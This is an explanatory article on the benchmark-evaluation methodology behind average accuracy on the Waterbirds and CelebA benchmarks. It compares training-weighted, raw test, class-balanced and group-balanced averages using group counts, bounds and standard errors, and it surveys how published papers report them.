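# How average accuracy is defined on Waterbirds and CelebA, and why it matters

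## What do Waterbirds and CelebA test, and how are their test sets built?

Waterbirds and CelebA are two sets of labelled photographs that machine-learning researchers use to test whether an image classifier relies on a misleading cue. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds on Waterbirds, where the misleading cue is the background, and blond celebrities from all others on CelebA, where the cue is gender. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) set up both tasks in their present form. Researchers still use them, and *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) tests a method that generates extra training images on both.

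Papers on Waterbirds and CelebA usually report worst-group accuracy and average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy has a settled definition, which is the accuracy on the kind of picture that the classifier handles worst. Average accuracy is computed in at least four ways, and on Waterbirds these can give results more than ten points apart for the same model. The results differ because of the mix of pictures in the test sets, which varies between the two benchmarks and, on Waterbirds, also differs from the mix in the training set.

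### Spurious correlations and groups

A spurious correlation links a feature of the input to the correct label in most of the training data, even though that feature isn't what makes the label correct. For example, most photographs of ducks and gulls have water in them. A classifier trained on such photographs can score well by treating water as the sign of a waterbird, but it will then misclassify a mallard in a forest. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) describes a higher-stakes example in online comments, where mentions of certain races or religions correlate with toxicity. Classifiers trained on these comments do badly on harmless comments that mention those races or religions.

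To measure this kind of failure, researchers divide the images into four groups, one for each combination of the two true labels and the two values of the misleading attribute. The Waterbirds groups are landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The CelebA groups are dark-haired women, dark-haired men, blond women and blond men, where "dark-haired" means anyone the dataset does not mark as blond. Group accuracy is the share of a group's test images that the classifier gets right, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four group accuracies.

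Liu and colleagues reported an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on all four groups in each dataset. On Waterbirds, it correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water, but only 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, it correctly classified 99.3% of dark-haired men, 95.1% of dark-haired women and 89.1% of blond women, but only 47.2% of blond men.

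Rare labels probably add to the difficulty caused by the misleading cue. Waterbirds make up only 23% of the Waterbirds training images, and blonds 15% of CelebA's. Liu and colleagues found that waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label, were 2.4 times as common among a first network's training errors as in the training data overall. Their method trains a second network with extra weight on those errors. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the extra-weighted set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, lists both class imbalance and spurious correlation for Waterbirds and CelebA.

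### Standard training and group DRO

Standard training goes by the name empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the network weights θ that make the average loss over the *n* training images as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its label and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the network's prediction departs from the label. The objective weights every image equally. Only 56 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images show waterbirds on land, so that group has about 1% of the weight, and a network can reach a low average loss while getting most of the group wrong.

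Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the overall average with the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of training images in group *g*. Sagawa and colleagues reach this formula by asking for a low loss under every possible mixture of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and it is largest when all the weight sits on the worst group, so guarding against every mixture comes down to guarding against that one group. The method needs to know the group of each training image. At test time the network sees the image alone.

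Changing the objective does little if the network is large enough to fit every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and the two objectives are nearly equal. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to that point with ordinary settings, group DRO reached a worst-group test accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds, against 60.0% for standard training, and both reached 41.1% on CelebA. With a strong penalty on large weights, standard training dropped to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA, while group DRO rose to 84.6% and 86.7%. Stopping after one pass through the training data had a similar effect, with standard training at 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, and group DRO at 86.0% and 88.3%.

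The "standard training" baseline therefore varies widely. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 6.7% to 60.0% within that one paper. Liu and colleagues, who tuned their settings for the worst group, report 72.6%, and Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) report 76.8% in *ExMap*.

### How Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset in which every photograph has a species label and a pixel-level outline of the bird. Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds (albatross, auklet, cormorant, frigatebird, fulmar, gull, jaeger, kittiwake, pelican, puffin and tern) and waterfowl (gadwall, grebe, mallard, merganser, guillemot and Pacific loon) as waterbirds, and every other species as a landbird. They cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a large database of scene photographs. The water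 scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The remaining 5% of each have the opposite background. Waterbirds keeps CUB's official split into training and test photographs, but a random 20% of the training photographs are set aside as a validation set. Researchers use this set to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training.

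In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some of the Places scenes in Waterbirds already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" could also show a waterbird, and that some land species were labeled as waterbirds because of similar names. They removed the images with extra birds, corrected the labels, and reported that standard training then reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 60% in the original paper. Some of that gain probably did not come from the cleaning, since Liu and colleagues got 72.6% with the uncorrected images. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) mention the wrong labels but still use the original version.

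### The group counts

The table gives the number of images in each group for the original Waterbirds and for CelebA, with each group's share of its set in brackets.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 642 (11.1%) |
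| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 642 (11.1%) |
| Waterbirds | All groups | 4,795 | 5,794 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired women | 71,629 (44.0%) | 9,767 (48.9%) |
| CelebA | Dark-haired men | 66,874 (41.1%) | 7,535 (37.7%) |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,480 (12.4%) |
| CelebA | Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 180 (0.9%) |
| CelebA | All groups | 162,770 | 19,962 |

Chakraborty and colleagues list all sixteen group counts, which add up to the totals that Yang and colleagues give for each set. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) has the same training counts. Two other papers appear to contain errors. Hill and colleagues list 2,225 images for each landbird group in the test set, which would leave the total 60 images short. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised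 Learning* (2026) has 1,018 training waterbirds on water, which makes a training set of 4,756 rather than the 4,795 that Sagawa and colleagues report.

### Why the Waterbirds test set splits each bird type evenly

For the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues put half of each bird type on each background, instead of following the 95% rule, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. The test set contains 1,284 waterbirds. At the training ratio, about 64 of them would appear on land, and worst-group accuracy is often the accuracy on that group. An accuracy *p* measured on *n* images has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 5.7 points on 64 images, compared with about 1.8 points on the 642 images of waterbirds on land that the test set actually has.

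The even split matters more in the validation set, which is smaller and has 266 waterbirds. At the training ratio, about 13 of them would be on land, and the standard error at 70% accuracy would be almost 13 points. The even split puts 133 on land and lowers the standard error to 4 points. Choosing between training settings by worst-group accuracy on 13 images would largely be a matter of luck, and Sagawa and colleagues say they would expect tuning on a skewed validation set to be harder and noisier. They also warn that in a typical application the validation set might well be a random sample of the same skewed data, without an even split.

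The Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups from the training set. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, called the minority groups, make up 5% of the training images and 50% of the test images. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set and exactly half of the test set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, rather than reporting the share of all test images classified correctly.

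The Waterbirds test set is split evenly between backgrounds within each bird type, but it has many more landbirds than waterbirds. Landbirds make up 78% of the test images, nearly the same as their 77% share of the training images, and each landbird group is about three and a half times the size of each waterbird group. *AIM* (2025), however, describes the validation and test images as equally distributed across the four groups, and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the test set as balanced across all combinations of bird and background. Read literally, either description would mean about 1,450 test images in each group. *SwordBench* (2026) also calls the held-out sets balanced, but shows that it means balanced within each bird type by giving those shares (95% and 5% in training, 50% and 50% in the held-out sets).

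### CelebA and its official split

CelebA dates from 2015 and is a general collection of celebrity faces labeled with many attributes. Sagawa and colleagues used its *Blond_Hair* attribute as the label to predict and its *Male* attribute as the misleading cue. They kept the official training, validation and test sets, which are not balanced by group. For Waterbirds, they made the images themselves and could paste as many waterbirds into forests as they had waterbirds. They had no comparable way to produce more photographs of blond men, and discarding test images until the groups were equal would have left 180 in each.

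The CelebA test set therefore keeps roughly the proportions of the training set. Chakraborty and colleagues assume the split was random and describe the group distributions as equal, which slightly overstates the similarity. Dark-haired women make up 44.0% of the training set and 48.9% of the test set, and drawing 20,000 images individually at random would almost never produce a gap that wide. The change is small compared with Waterbirds, where one group goes from 1% to 11% and another from 4% to 39%. Hill and colleagues treat Waterbirds as the only one of their four benchmarks with a shift between training and held-out data.

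The cue also works differently on CelebA. In the Waterbirds training set, according to Hill and colleagues, 98.4% of images with a land background show a landbird and 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird, so the background helps identify both kinds of bird. In CelebA, 98.0% of the men are not blond, but only 24.2% of the women are blond. A classifier that used only gender could do no better than predict "not blond" every time, which would be right for 85% of the training images. Gender is mainly useful for ruling out blond hair, and the errors it causes should fall mostly on blond men.

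The CelebA test set also gives the least precise accuracy estimate for that group, which has 180 images. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 3.4 points, nearly twice that for waterbirds on land, and misclassifying one more image lowers the group's accuracy by more than half a point.

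## What are the different averages, and how is each computed?

All four averages in use on Waterbirds and CelebA are weighted sums of the same four group accuracies:

$$A = \sum_{g} w_g\, a_g$$

Here *a*<sub>g</sub> is the accuracy on the test images in group *g*, and *w*<sub>g</sub> is the weight of that group. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. A trained model's group accuracies are fixed for a given test set, so its averages can differ only because of the weights.

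### The four sets of weights

Let *m*<sub>g</sub> be the number of training images in group *g* and *m* the size of the training set, and let *n*<sub>g</sub> and *n* be the same two numbers for the test set. (In the formula for group DRO above, *n*<sub>g</sub> stood for training images. From here on it stands for test images.)

The training-weighted average uses each group's share of the training set:

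$$w_g = \frac{m_g}{m}$$

This weighted average estimates how often the model would be right on new images with the same mix of groups as the training set. The weights come from the training set, but the accuracies come from test images, because accuracy on the training images would be too high, especially for rare groups. In one group DRO network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower in the largest.

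*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the same calculation and says the reason for it is that the minority groups are small. Their small size is actually why the test set is split evenly, and the training-set weights undo the effect of that split on the average.

The raw test average uses each group's share of the test set:

$$w_g = \frac{n_g}{n}$$

The plain test average is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test images, and computing it requires no group labels. On Waterbirds, it estimates accuracy for a population where landbirds are far more common than waterbirds but each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on land or water. On CelebA, it estimates accuracy for a population similar to the original collection of celebrity photographs.

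The class-balanced average gives each class half of the weight and divides that half between the class's two groups according to their test counts:

$$w_g = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n_g}{n_{y}}$$

where *n*<sub>y</sub> is the number of test images in the class that group *g* belongs to. A simpler way to get the same number is to compute the accuracy on each class and take the mean of the two. This requires the true labels but not the misleading attribute. The corresponding population has as many waterbirds as landbirds, or as many blond people as dark-haired people, and keeps the test set's mix of groups within each class.

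The group-balanced average gives every group the same weight:

$$w_g = \frac{1}{4}$$

The unweighted average is the mean of the four group accuracies. It estimates accuracy in a population where all four groups are equally common. Yang and colleagues call it "adjusted accuracy", but other papers use that term for a different average.

The table gives the weights, which follow from the group counts. Luo and colleagues and *Mind the GAP* (2024) report the same counts as Chakraborty and colleagues.

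| Dataset | Group | Training-weighted | Raw test | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 0.730 | 0.389 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 0.038 | 0.389 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 0.012 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 0.220 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired women | 0.440 | 0.489 | 0.282 | 0.250 |
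| CelebA | Dark-haired men | 0.411 | 0.377 | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| CelebA | Blond women | 0.141 | 0.124 | 0.466 | 0.250 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.250 |

### A worked example

Take an invented Waterbirds model that correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 75% of landbirds on water, 70% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 70%. Its training-weighted average is

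$$0.7295 \times 99 + 0.0384 \times 75 + 0.0117 \times 70 + 0.2204 \times 95 = 96.9$$

Its raw test average is

$$0.3892 \times 99 + 0.3892 \times 75 + 0.1108 \times 70 + 0.1108 \times 95 = 86.0$$

which corresponds to about 4,983 correct answers on 5,794 images. Its group-balanced average is

$$\frac{99 + 75 + 70 + 95}{4} = 84.8$$

The same predictions give an average accuracy of 96.9%, 86.0% or 84.8%, depending on how the average is computed. Most of the difference between the first two comes from landbirds on water. The model gets a quarter of them wrong, and these errors lower the training-weighted average by about 1 point and the raw test average by 9.7 points.

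The worst group barely affects the training-weighted average. If the model misclassified every waterbird on land, its worst-group accuracy would drop from 70% to zero, but its training-weighted average would drop only from 96.9% to 96.0%. The raw test average would drop from 86.0% to 78.2%.

### Class-balanced and group-balanced averages

The invented model has an accuracy of 87% on landbirds (the mean of 99 and 75) and 82.5% on waterbirds (the mean of 70 and 95). The mean of those two is 84.75%, exactly its group-balanced average. The two averages coincide for every model on the Waterbirds test set. Each class there has two groups of equal size, so *n*<sub>g</sub> is half of *n*<sub>y</sub>, and the class-balanced weight is

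$$w_g = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n_g}{n_y} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

The published results agree. Yang and colleagues report both averages on Waterbirds, and the two columns are identical for every method.

The class-balanced and group-balanced averages are equal here because of the test set's composition, and they would differ with a different split. If the test set had the training mix, 95% of each class would have the matching background, so the invented model's class-balanced average would be 95.8%, while its group-balanced average would still be 84.8%. The Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, so the two averages differ very slightly there, by less than a hundredth of a point for the invented model.

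The raw test average on Waterbirds is also close to the group-balanced average for most models. Both averages weight the two backgrounds equally within each class, so they differ only in how much each class counts. The raw average is higher by 0.278 times the gap between landbird accuracy and waterbird accuracy. For the invented model, the gap is 4.5 points, so the raw average is 0.278 × 4.5 = 1.25 points higher. In Yang and colleagues' results with group labels available in training and validation, the difference is at most 2.5 points.

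On CelebA, the class-balanced and group-balanced averages are different because women far outnumber men among blonds. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives

$$A_{\text{class}} - A_{\text{group}} = 0.032\,(a_{\text{dark women}} - a_{\text{dark men}}) + 0.216\,(a_{\text{blond women}} - a_{\text{blond men}})$$

The second term usually dominates. For the ordinarily trained CelebA network of Liu and colleagues from the previous section, the gap between blond women and blond men is 41.9 points, and the averages work out as follows:

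| Average | Accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|
| Training-weighted | 95.6% |
| Raw test | 95.5% |
| Class-balanced | 91.6% |
| Group-balanced | 82.7% |

Yang and colleagues found a similar difference for standard training on CelebA, with a class-balanced average of 93.4% and a group-balanced average of 86.9%. The difference is smaller for methods that do well on blond men. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a network's last layer on group-balanced data, had a class-balanced average of 93.1% and a group-balanced average of 92.3%.

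### Reweighting as importance weighting

The training-weighted average is an example of importance weighting, a general method for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. The population of interest is the target, and the population that the sample comes from is the source. Each sampled item counts in proportion to how much more common it is in the target than in the source. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the weight as the ratio of the two probability densities,

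$$v(x, y) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x, y)}{p_{\text{source}}(x, y)}$$

and adds the condition that anything that can occur in the target must also be able to occur in the source. No weight can make up for a kind of image that is missing from the sample. Waterbirds and CelebA have test images in all four groups, so this is not a problem at the level of groups.

For the training-weighted average, the source is the test set and the target is the population that the training set represents. Each test image in group *g* gets the weight

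$$v_g = \frac{m_g/m}{n_g/n}$$

Let *c*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the model classifies test image *i* correctly and 0 if it does not. The weighted test accuracy is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_{g(i)}\, c_i \;=\; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, v_g\, a_g \;=\; \sum_g \frac{m_g}{m}\, a_g$$

The first step groups the images, and the test share *n*<sub>g</sub>/*n* cancels in the second. On Waterbirds, each landbird on land counts as 1.87 images and each waterbird on water as 1.99, while each image from either minority group counts as about a tenth of an image. On CelebA, an image from any of the four groups counts as between 0.90 and 1.13 images.

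The other averages use the same scheme with different targets. *Balanced error rate* (Hsu, 2023) considers two subgroups, one of them rare in the source, and a target in which each makes up half. Each example gets a weight of ½ divided by its subgroup's probability in the source. That probability cancels in the expected value, leaving the unweighted mean of the two subgroups' error rates. If the subgroups are the two classes, this mean is the balanced error rate, which is 1 minus the class-balanced average.

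Researchers also use importance weights during training. Sagawa and colleagues tested a baseline that weights each group by the inverse of its frequency in the training set, so that the network trains as if all four groups were equally common. On Waterbirds, this baseline reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 63.7% for standard training and 91.4% for group DRO. The training-weighted average instead reweights accuracy on a more balanced test set to match the skewed group proportions of the training set.

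### The assumption behind reweighting

The training-weighted average weights each image only by its group, so it corrects only for differences in group shares between the training and test sets. It estimates accuracy on the training population only if the images within each group have the same distribution in both sets. For example, waterbirds on land should have the same mix of sizes, lighting and species in the test set as in training.

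*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* states this condition formally. It splits the input into a group feature *x*<sub>1</sub>, such as the background, and everything else, *x*<sub>2</sub>. The combinations of label and group feature may become more or less common, but the distribution of *x*<sub>2</sub> given the label and *x*<sub>1</sub> must stay the same. The ratio of densities then simplifies to a ratio of group shares:

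$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x, y)}{p_{\text{source}}(x, y)} = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_1, y)}{p_{\text{source}}(x_1, y)}$$

In Hsu's derivation, the weighted error rate estimates a weighted sum of the source's subgroup error rates whether or not this assumption holds. Only the last step, which equates that sum with the error rate in the target, depends on the assumption. If the assumption fails, the training-weighted average still correctly summarizes the four test accuracies, but it may be too high or too low as a forecast of accuracy on new images from the training population.

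On Waterbirds the assumption is plausible, because Sagawa and colleagues made the training and test images with the same procedure and the same kinds of background. It is less certain on CelebA, where group shares differ between training and test by more than chance would explain, so the official split may not be random in other respects either. Luo and colleagues point out that a few visual subtypes can dominate a group, and that balancing the four groups doesn't change the mix of subtypes inside them. Reweighting doesn't change that mix either. *Mandoline* (2021), a method for evaluating models under such shifts, has the user specify which properties change between source and target.

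Group labels make the weights easy to compute on these two benchmarks. In *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) address the harder case where neither the groups nor the target images are labelled. They choose weights that make the reweighted source images resemble the target images. In one Waterbirds test, the target contained only the two minority groups, and the 10% of training images with the largest estimated weights included slightly over 80% of the training images from those groups.

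### How far apart two averages can be

The difference between two averages of the same model depends on how different the weights are and how unequal the group accuracies are. Let *w* and *w′* be two sets of weights. Then

$$A - A' = \sum_g (w_g - w'_g)\, a_g = \sum_g (w_g - w'_g)(a_g - c)$$

for any constant *c*. Subtracting *c* changes nothing because both sets of weights add up to 1, so their differences add up to zero. Now let *R* be the range of the group accuracies, meaning the highest minus the lowest, and choose *c* halfway between those two. No group accuracy is then more than *R*/2 away from *c*, and so

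$$|A - A'| \;\le\; \frac{R}{2}\sum_g |w_g - w'_g| \;=\; D \times R, \qquad D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |w_g - w'_g|$$

*D* is the total variation distance between the two sets of weights, which is the share of the total weight you would have to move between groups to turn one set into the other. It ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1, when no group has weight in both. The table gives *D* for each pair of averages.

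| Pair of averages | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training-weighted and raw test | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Training-weighted and class-balanced | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Training-weighted and group-balanced | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Raw test and class-balanced | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Raw test and group-balanced | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Class-balanced and group-balanced | 0 | 0.25 |

The first row shows why reweighting to the training mix matters on Waterbirds but hardly at all on CelebA. The invented Waterbirds model has a range of 29 points, so its training-weighted and raw test averages can differ by at most 0.45 × 29, or about 13 points. They actually differ by 10.9 points. On CelebA, the two averages for a model with the same range could differ by at most 1.4 points.

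No tighter bound is possible without more information about the model. The background-only Waterbirds classifier from the previous section reaches the bound. Its range is 100 points, and its averages, 95% and 50%, differ by the full 45 points that the bound allows. To reach the bound on CelebA, a classifier would have to label every woman blond and every man dark-haired. Its training-weighted average would then be 55% and its raw test average 50%. Trained networks do far better, and their errors follow a different pattern. For Liu and colleagues' network, the bound is 2.6 points, but the two averages differ by less than 0.1 points.

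Maity and colleagues derive a similar bound for the error from using the wrong importance weights. If a performance measure never exceeds *B* in absolute value, the error is at most *B* times the mean absolute error of the weights, which is 2*D* when the weights depend only on the group. For accuracy, *B* is 1, so their bound would allow the training-weighted and raw test averages on Waterbirds to differ by up to 90 points. It is looser because it also covers measures that can go as low as −*B*, while accuracy cannot be negative.

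On CelebA, the training-weighted and raw test averages are nearly interchangeable because the distance between their weights is small (first row). The class-balanced and group-balanced averages differ more from the raw test average. Switching to either one shifts 37% of the weight, more than the same change does on Waterbirds.

### The sampling error of each average

A test set is a finite sample, so each average also has a standard error. The variance of a single group accuracy is the square of the standard error in the previous section, *a*<sub>g</sub>(1 − *a*<sub>g</sub>)/*n*<sub>g</sub>. Multiplying the accuracy by the weight *w*<sub>g</sub> multiplies the variance by *w*<sub>g</sub> squared. If the groups are independent samples, the variances add up, and the standard error of the average is

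$$\text{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\sum_g w_g^2\,\frac{a_g(1-a_g)}{n_g}}$$

For the invented Waterbirds model, the formula gives standard errors of about 0.25 points for the training-weighted average, 0.43 for the raw test average and 0.55 for the group-balanced average. The training-weighted average is the most precise because most of its weight is on landbirds on land, where the model is nearly always right and the test set has 2,255 images. Sagawa and colleagues report standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3 points for training-weighted averages between 93.5% and 97.0% on Waterbirds, which is consistent with the formula.

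The even split of the Waterbirds test set makes the training-weighted average only slightly less precise. Its standard error for the invented model is 0.25 points, and would be 0.22 if the 5,794 test images had the training mix. Estimating the group-balanced average from a test set with the training mix would be much less precise, because each waterbird on land would need a weight of about 21. The standard error would be 1.6 points instead of 0.55. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) discusses this problem of extreme weights and describes one remedy, comparing two subgroups on a shared target distribution where both have enough data.

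On CelebA, the group-balanced average has a large standard error because a quarter of its weight is on 180 images of blond men. For Liu and colleagues' network, the standard error is 0.14 points for the raw test average, 0.32 for the class-balanced average and 0.95 for the group-balanced average. Blond men account for 97% of the variance in the group-balanced average.

These standard errors are for a single trained network and don't include the variation between training runs, which can be larger. Yang and colleagues trained each method three times with different random seeds. On Waterbirds, standard training had a raw test average of 84.1% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, about four times the invented model's standard error of 0.43.

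## Which average do published papers report?

Published papers have no common convention for average accuracy on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues introduced the training-weighted average in an appendix. Later papers have reported that average, the raw test average, or both, and some have plotted an "average accuracy" without defining it.

### The original rule

Sagawa and colleagues state the rule in one sentence at the end of the appendix paragraph on how they made Waterbirds. Because the test set splits each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, they compute accuracy separately for each of the four groups and then average the results, weighting each by the group's share of the "(skewed) training dataset".

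The paragraph on CelebA gives no such rule, only the official split and the two attributes. The paper's third dataset, MultiNLI, is a collection of sentence pairs. Its available examples were pooled and split at random, so the test set has the same mix of groups as the training set without any weighting. Average accuracy on CelebA and MultiNLI is therefore presumably the plain share of test examples classified correctly. If that is wrong for CelebA, it would hardly matter, because the training-weighted and raw test averages are almost equal on that dataset.

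The paper's main text doesn't mention the weights. It calls the average "in-distribution" accuracy and describes it as accuracy over training and test sets drawn from the same distribution. For Waterbirds, that description is accurate only after the reweighting. The main results table gives average accuracy for all three datasets under one heading.

The table lists an average accuracy of 97.3% for standard training on Waterbirds, which a reader who skips the appendix could easily mistake for the share of test images classified correctly. That share can be at most 95.6%. Worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, and the smallest test groups have 642 images each, so the network misclassified at least 257 of the 5,794 test images and classified at most 5,537 correctly.

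### Five papers compared

The table lists the average that five papers from 2019 to 2025 use on each dataset.

| Paper | Average on Waterbirds | Average on CelebA | Does the paper say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Training-weighted | Probably raw test | For Waterbirds only, in an appendix |
| Yang and colleagues | Raw test, class-balanced and group-balanced | The same three | Yes, in an appendix |
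| *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* | Training-weighted | Raw test | Yes, in an appendix |
| Vysogorets and colleagues | Training-weighted and raw test | No CelebA results | Yes, in a figure caption and an appendix |
| Hill and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | No |

Five papers are too few to estimate how common each practice is, but they show that "average accuracy on Waterbirds" has no default meaning, and that the definition, when given, is usually in an appendix.

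*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* has the clearest account of both datasets. It repeats the training-weighted rule for Waterbirds. For CelebA, it says that the validation and test sets have the same group distribution as the training set, so the ordinary test average already reflects that distribution. The match is only approximate, but it is close enough for the average.

The same paper also has a practical reason to keep the original rule. Its main results table covers eleven methods, and the results for nine of them come from earlier publications. The researchers ran only their own method and one baseline, so changing the average would have made those two results incomparable with the other nine.

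That table has an average column for each dataset, but the columns do not all use the same kind of average. The table also covers Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where colour is the misleading cue. Colour matches the class in 80% of training images, and the test set reverses the link. Standard training averages 27.8% on this dataset. A classifier that followed colour alone would be right on 80% of the training images, so 27.8% is almost certainly accuracy on the reversed test mix. "Avg" therefore means accuracy on the training mix for Waterbirds and accuracy on a deliberately shifted mix for Colored MNIST.

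Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) report both averages in *DRoP*. Their method discards part of the training set and keeps more examples from the classes or groups that a first network gets wrong. Their main comparison on Waterbirds uses the training-weighted average, to be fair to earlier methods. They object that this average puts their method at a disadvantage, because the method removes images mostly from the easy groups, which have nearly all the weight. An appendix adds the raw test average, which they call "more standard". That is a fair description of machine learning in general, where accuracy nearly always means the share of correct answers, but on Waterbirds the training-weighted average is the older convention.

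### A paper that does not say

Hill and colleagues plot "test average accuracy" for Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets but never define it. They study last-layer retraining, the family of methods that includes DFR. They conclude that its average accuracy is generally similar to that of standard training, and that it stays stable even where worst-group accuracy varies a lot.

How strongly the results support this conclusion for Waterbirds depends on which average was used, which the paper doesn't specify. Suppose that retraining raises accuracy on waterbirds on land by 20 points and changes nothing else. The raw test average would rise by 2.2 points, and the training-weighted average by 0.2. A stable training-weighted average is therefore weak evidence that the minority groups had little effect on overall performance, because even large changes in their accuracy barely affect it. A stable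 raw test average would be stronger evidence. The omission is a little surprising, since the paper singles out Waterbirds for the different mix of groups in its held-out data.

Published numbers sometimes reveal an unstated definition. The argument about the 257 misclassified images works for any set of weights. If the worst group has accuracy *a*<sub>worst</sub>, the average is highest when every other group is at 100% and the worst group is the one with the smallest weight, *w*<sub>min</sub>. So

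$$A \;\le\; 1 - w_{\min}\,(1 - a_{\text{worst}})$$

If the smallest group weight is w, the average accuracy can be at most 1 − w × (1 − worst-group accuracy). On Waterbirds, w is 0.012 for the training-weighted average, 0.111 for the raw test average and 0.25 for the group-balanced average. A reported average above one of the resulting limits cannot be that kind of average. The limits also apply to means over several training runs, because the inequality is linear in the average and worst-group accuracies.

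The next table shows it applied to five Waterbirds results, the first three from Sagawa and colleagues and the last two from *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*. ASAM is a variant of standard training that favors network weights that can be changed slightly without increasing the loss much, and ASGDRO combines this idea with group DRO.

| Result | Worst-group accuracy | Reported average | Highest possible raw test average | Highest possible group-balanced average |
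|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ordinary settings | 60.0% | 97.3% | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| Standard training, strong penalty | 21.3% | 95.7% | 91.3% | 80.3% |
| Standard training, one pass | 6.7% | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.7% |
| ASAM | 72.4% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 93.1% |
| ASGDRO | 91.0% | 92.6% | 99.0% | 97.8% |

The first four reported averages are above both ceilings. Among the four averages defined earlier, only the training-weighted one can produce them, which agrees with the two papers' descriptions. The ASGDRO result is compatible with every definition. The check generally works best on standard training, where the worst group is far behind the others, and fails on methods that bring the groups close together. The baseline row is therefore the best one for determining which average a paper used.

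The check rules out fewer definitions on CelebA, excluding only the group-balanced average. Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for standard training with ordinary settings. With that worst-group accuracy, a group-balanced average could not exceed 85.3%. The ceiling is 98.0% for a class-balanced average and higher for the other two, so the reported figure could be any of the three.

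### SubpopBench

SubpopBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, departs furthest from the original rule. They trained more than 10,000 networks to compare 20 methods: standard training, six methods designed for weak subgroups (including group DRO and DFR), nine for imbalanced classes, three for finding features that behave the same way in every group, and one that trains on blends of images.

For Waterbirds and CelebA, every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large general image collection. Training lasts 5,000 steps on Waterbirds and 30,000 on CelebA. Each method gets 16 random draws of its settings, such as the learning rate and the batch size. The researchers pick the settings that perform best on the validation set, train again with them under three random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation. Each method therefore gets the same number of tuning attempts, which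 is rarely true when a paper copies its baselines from earlier work.

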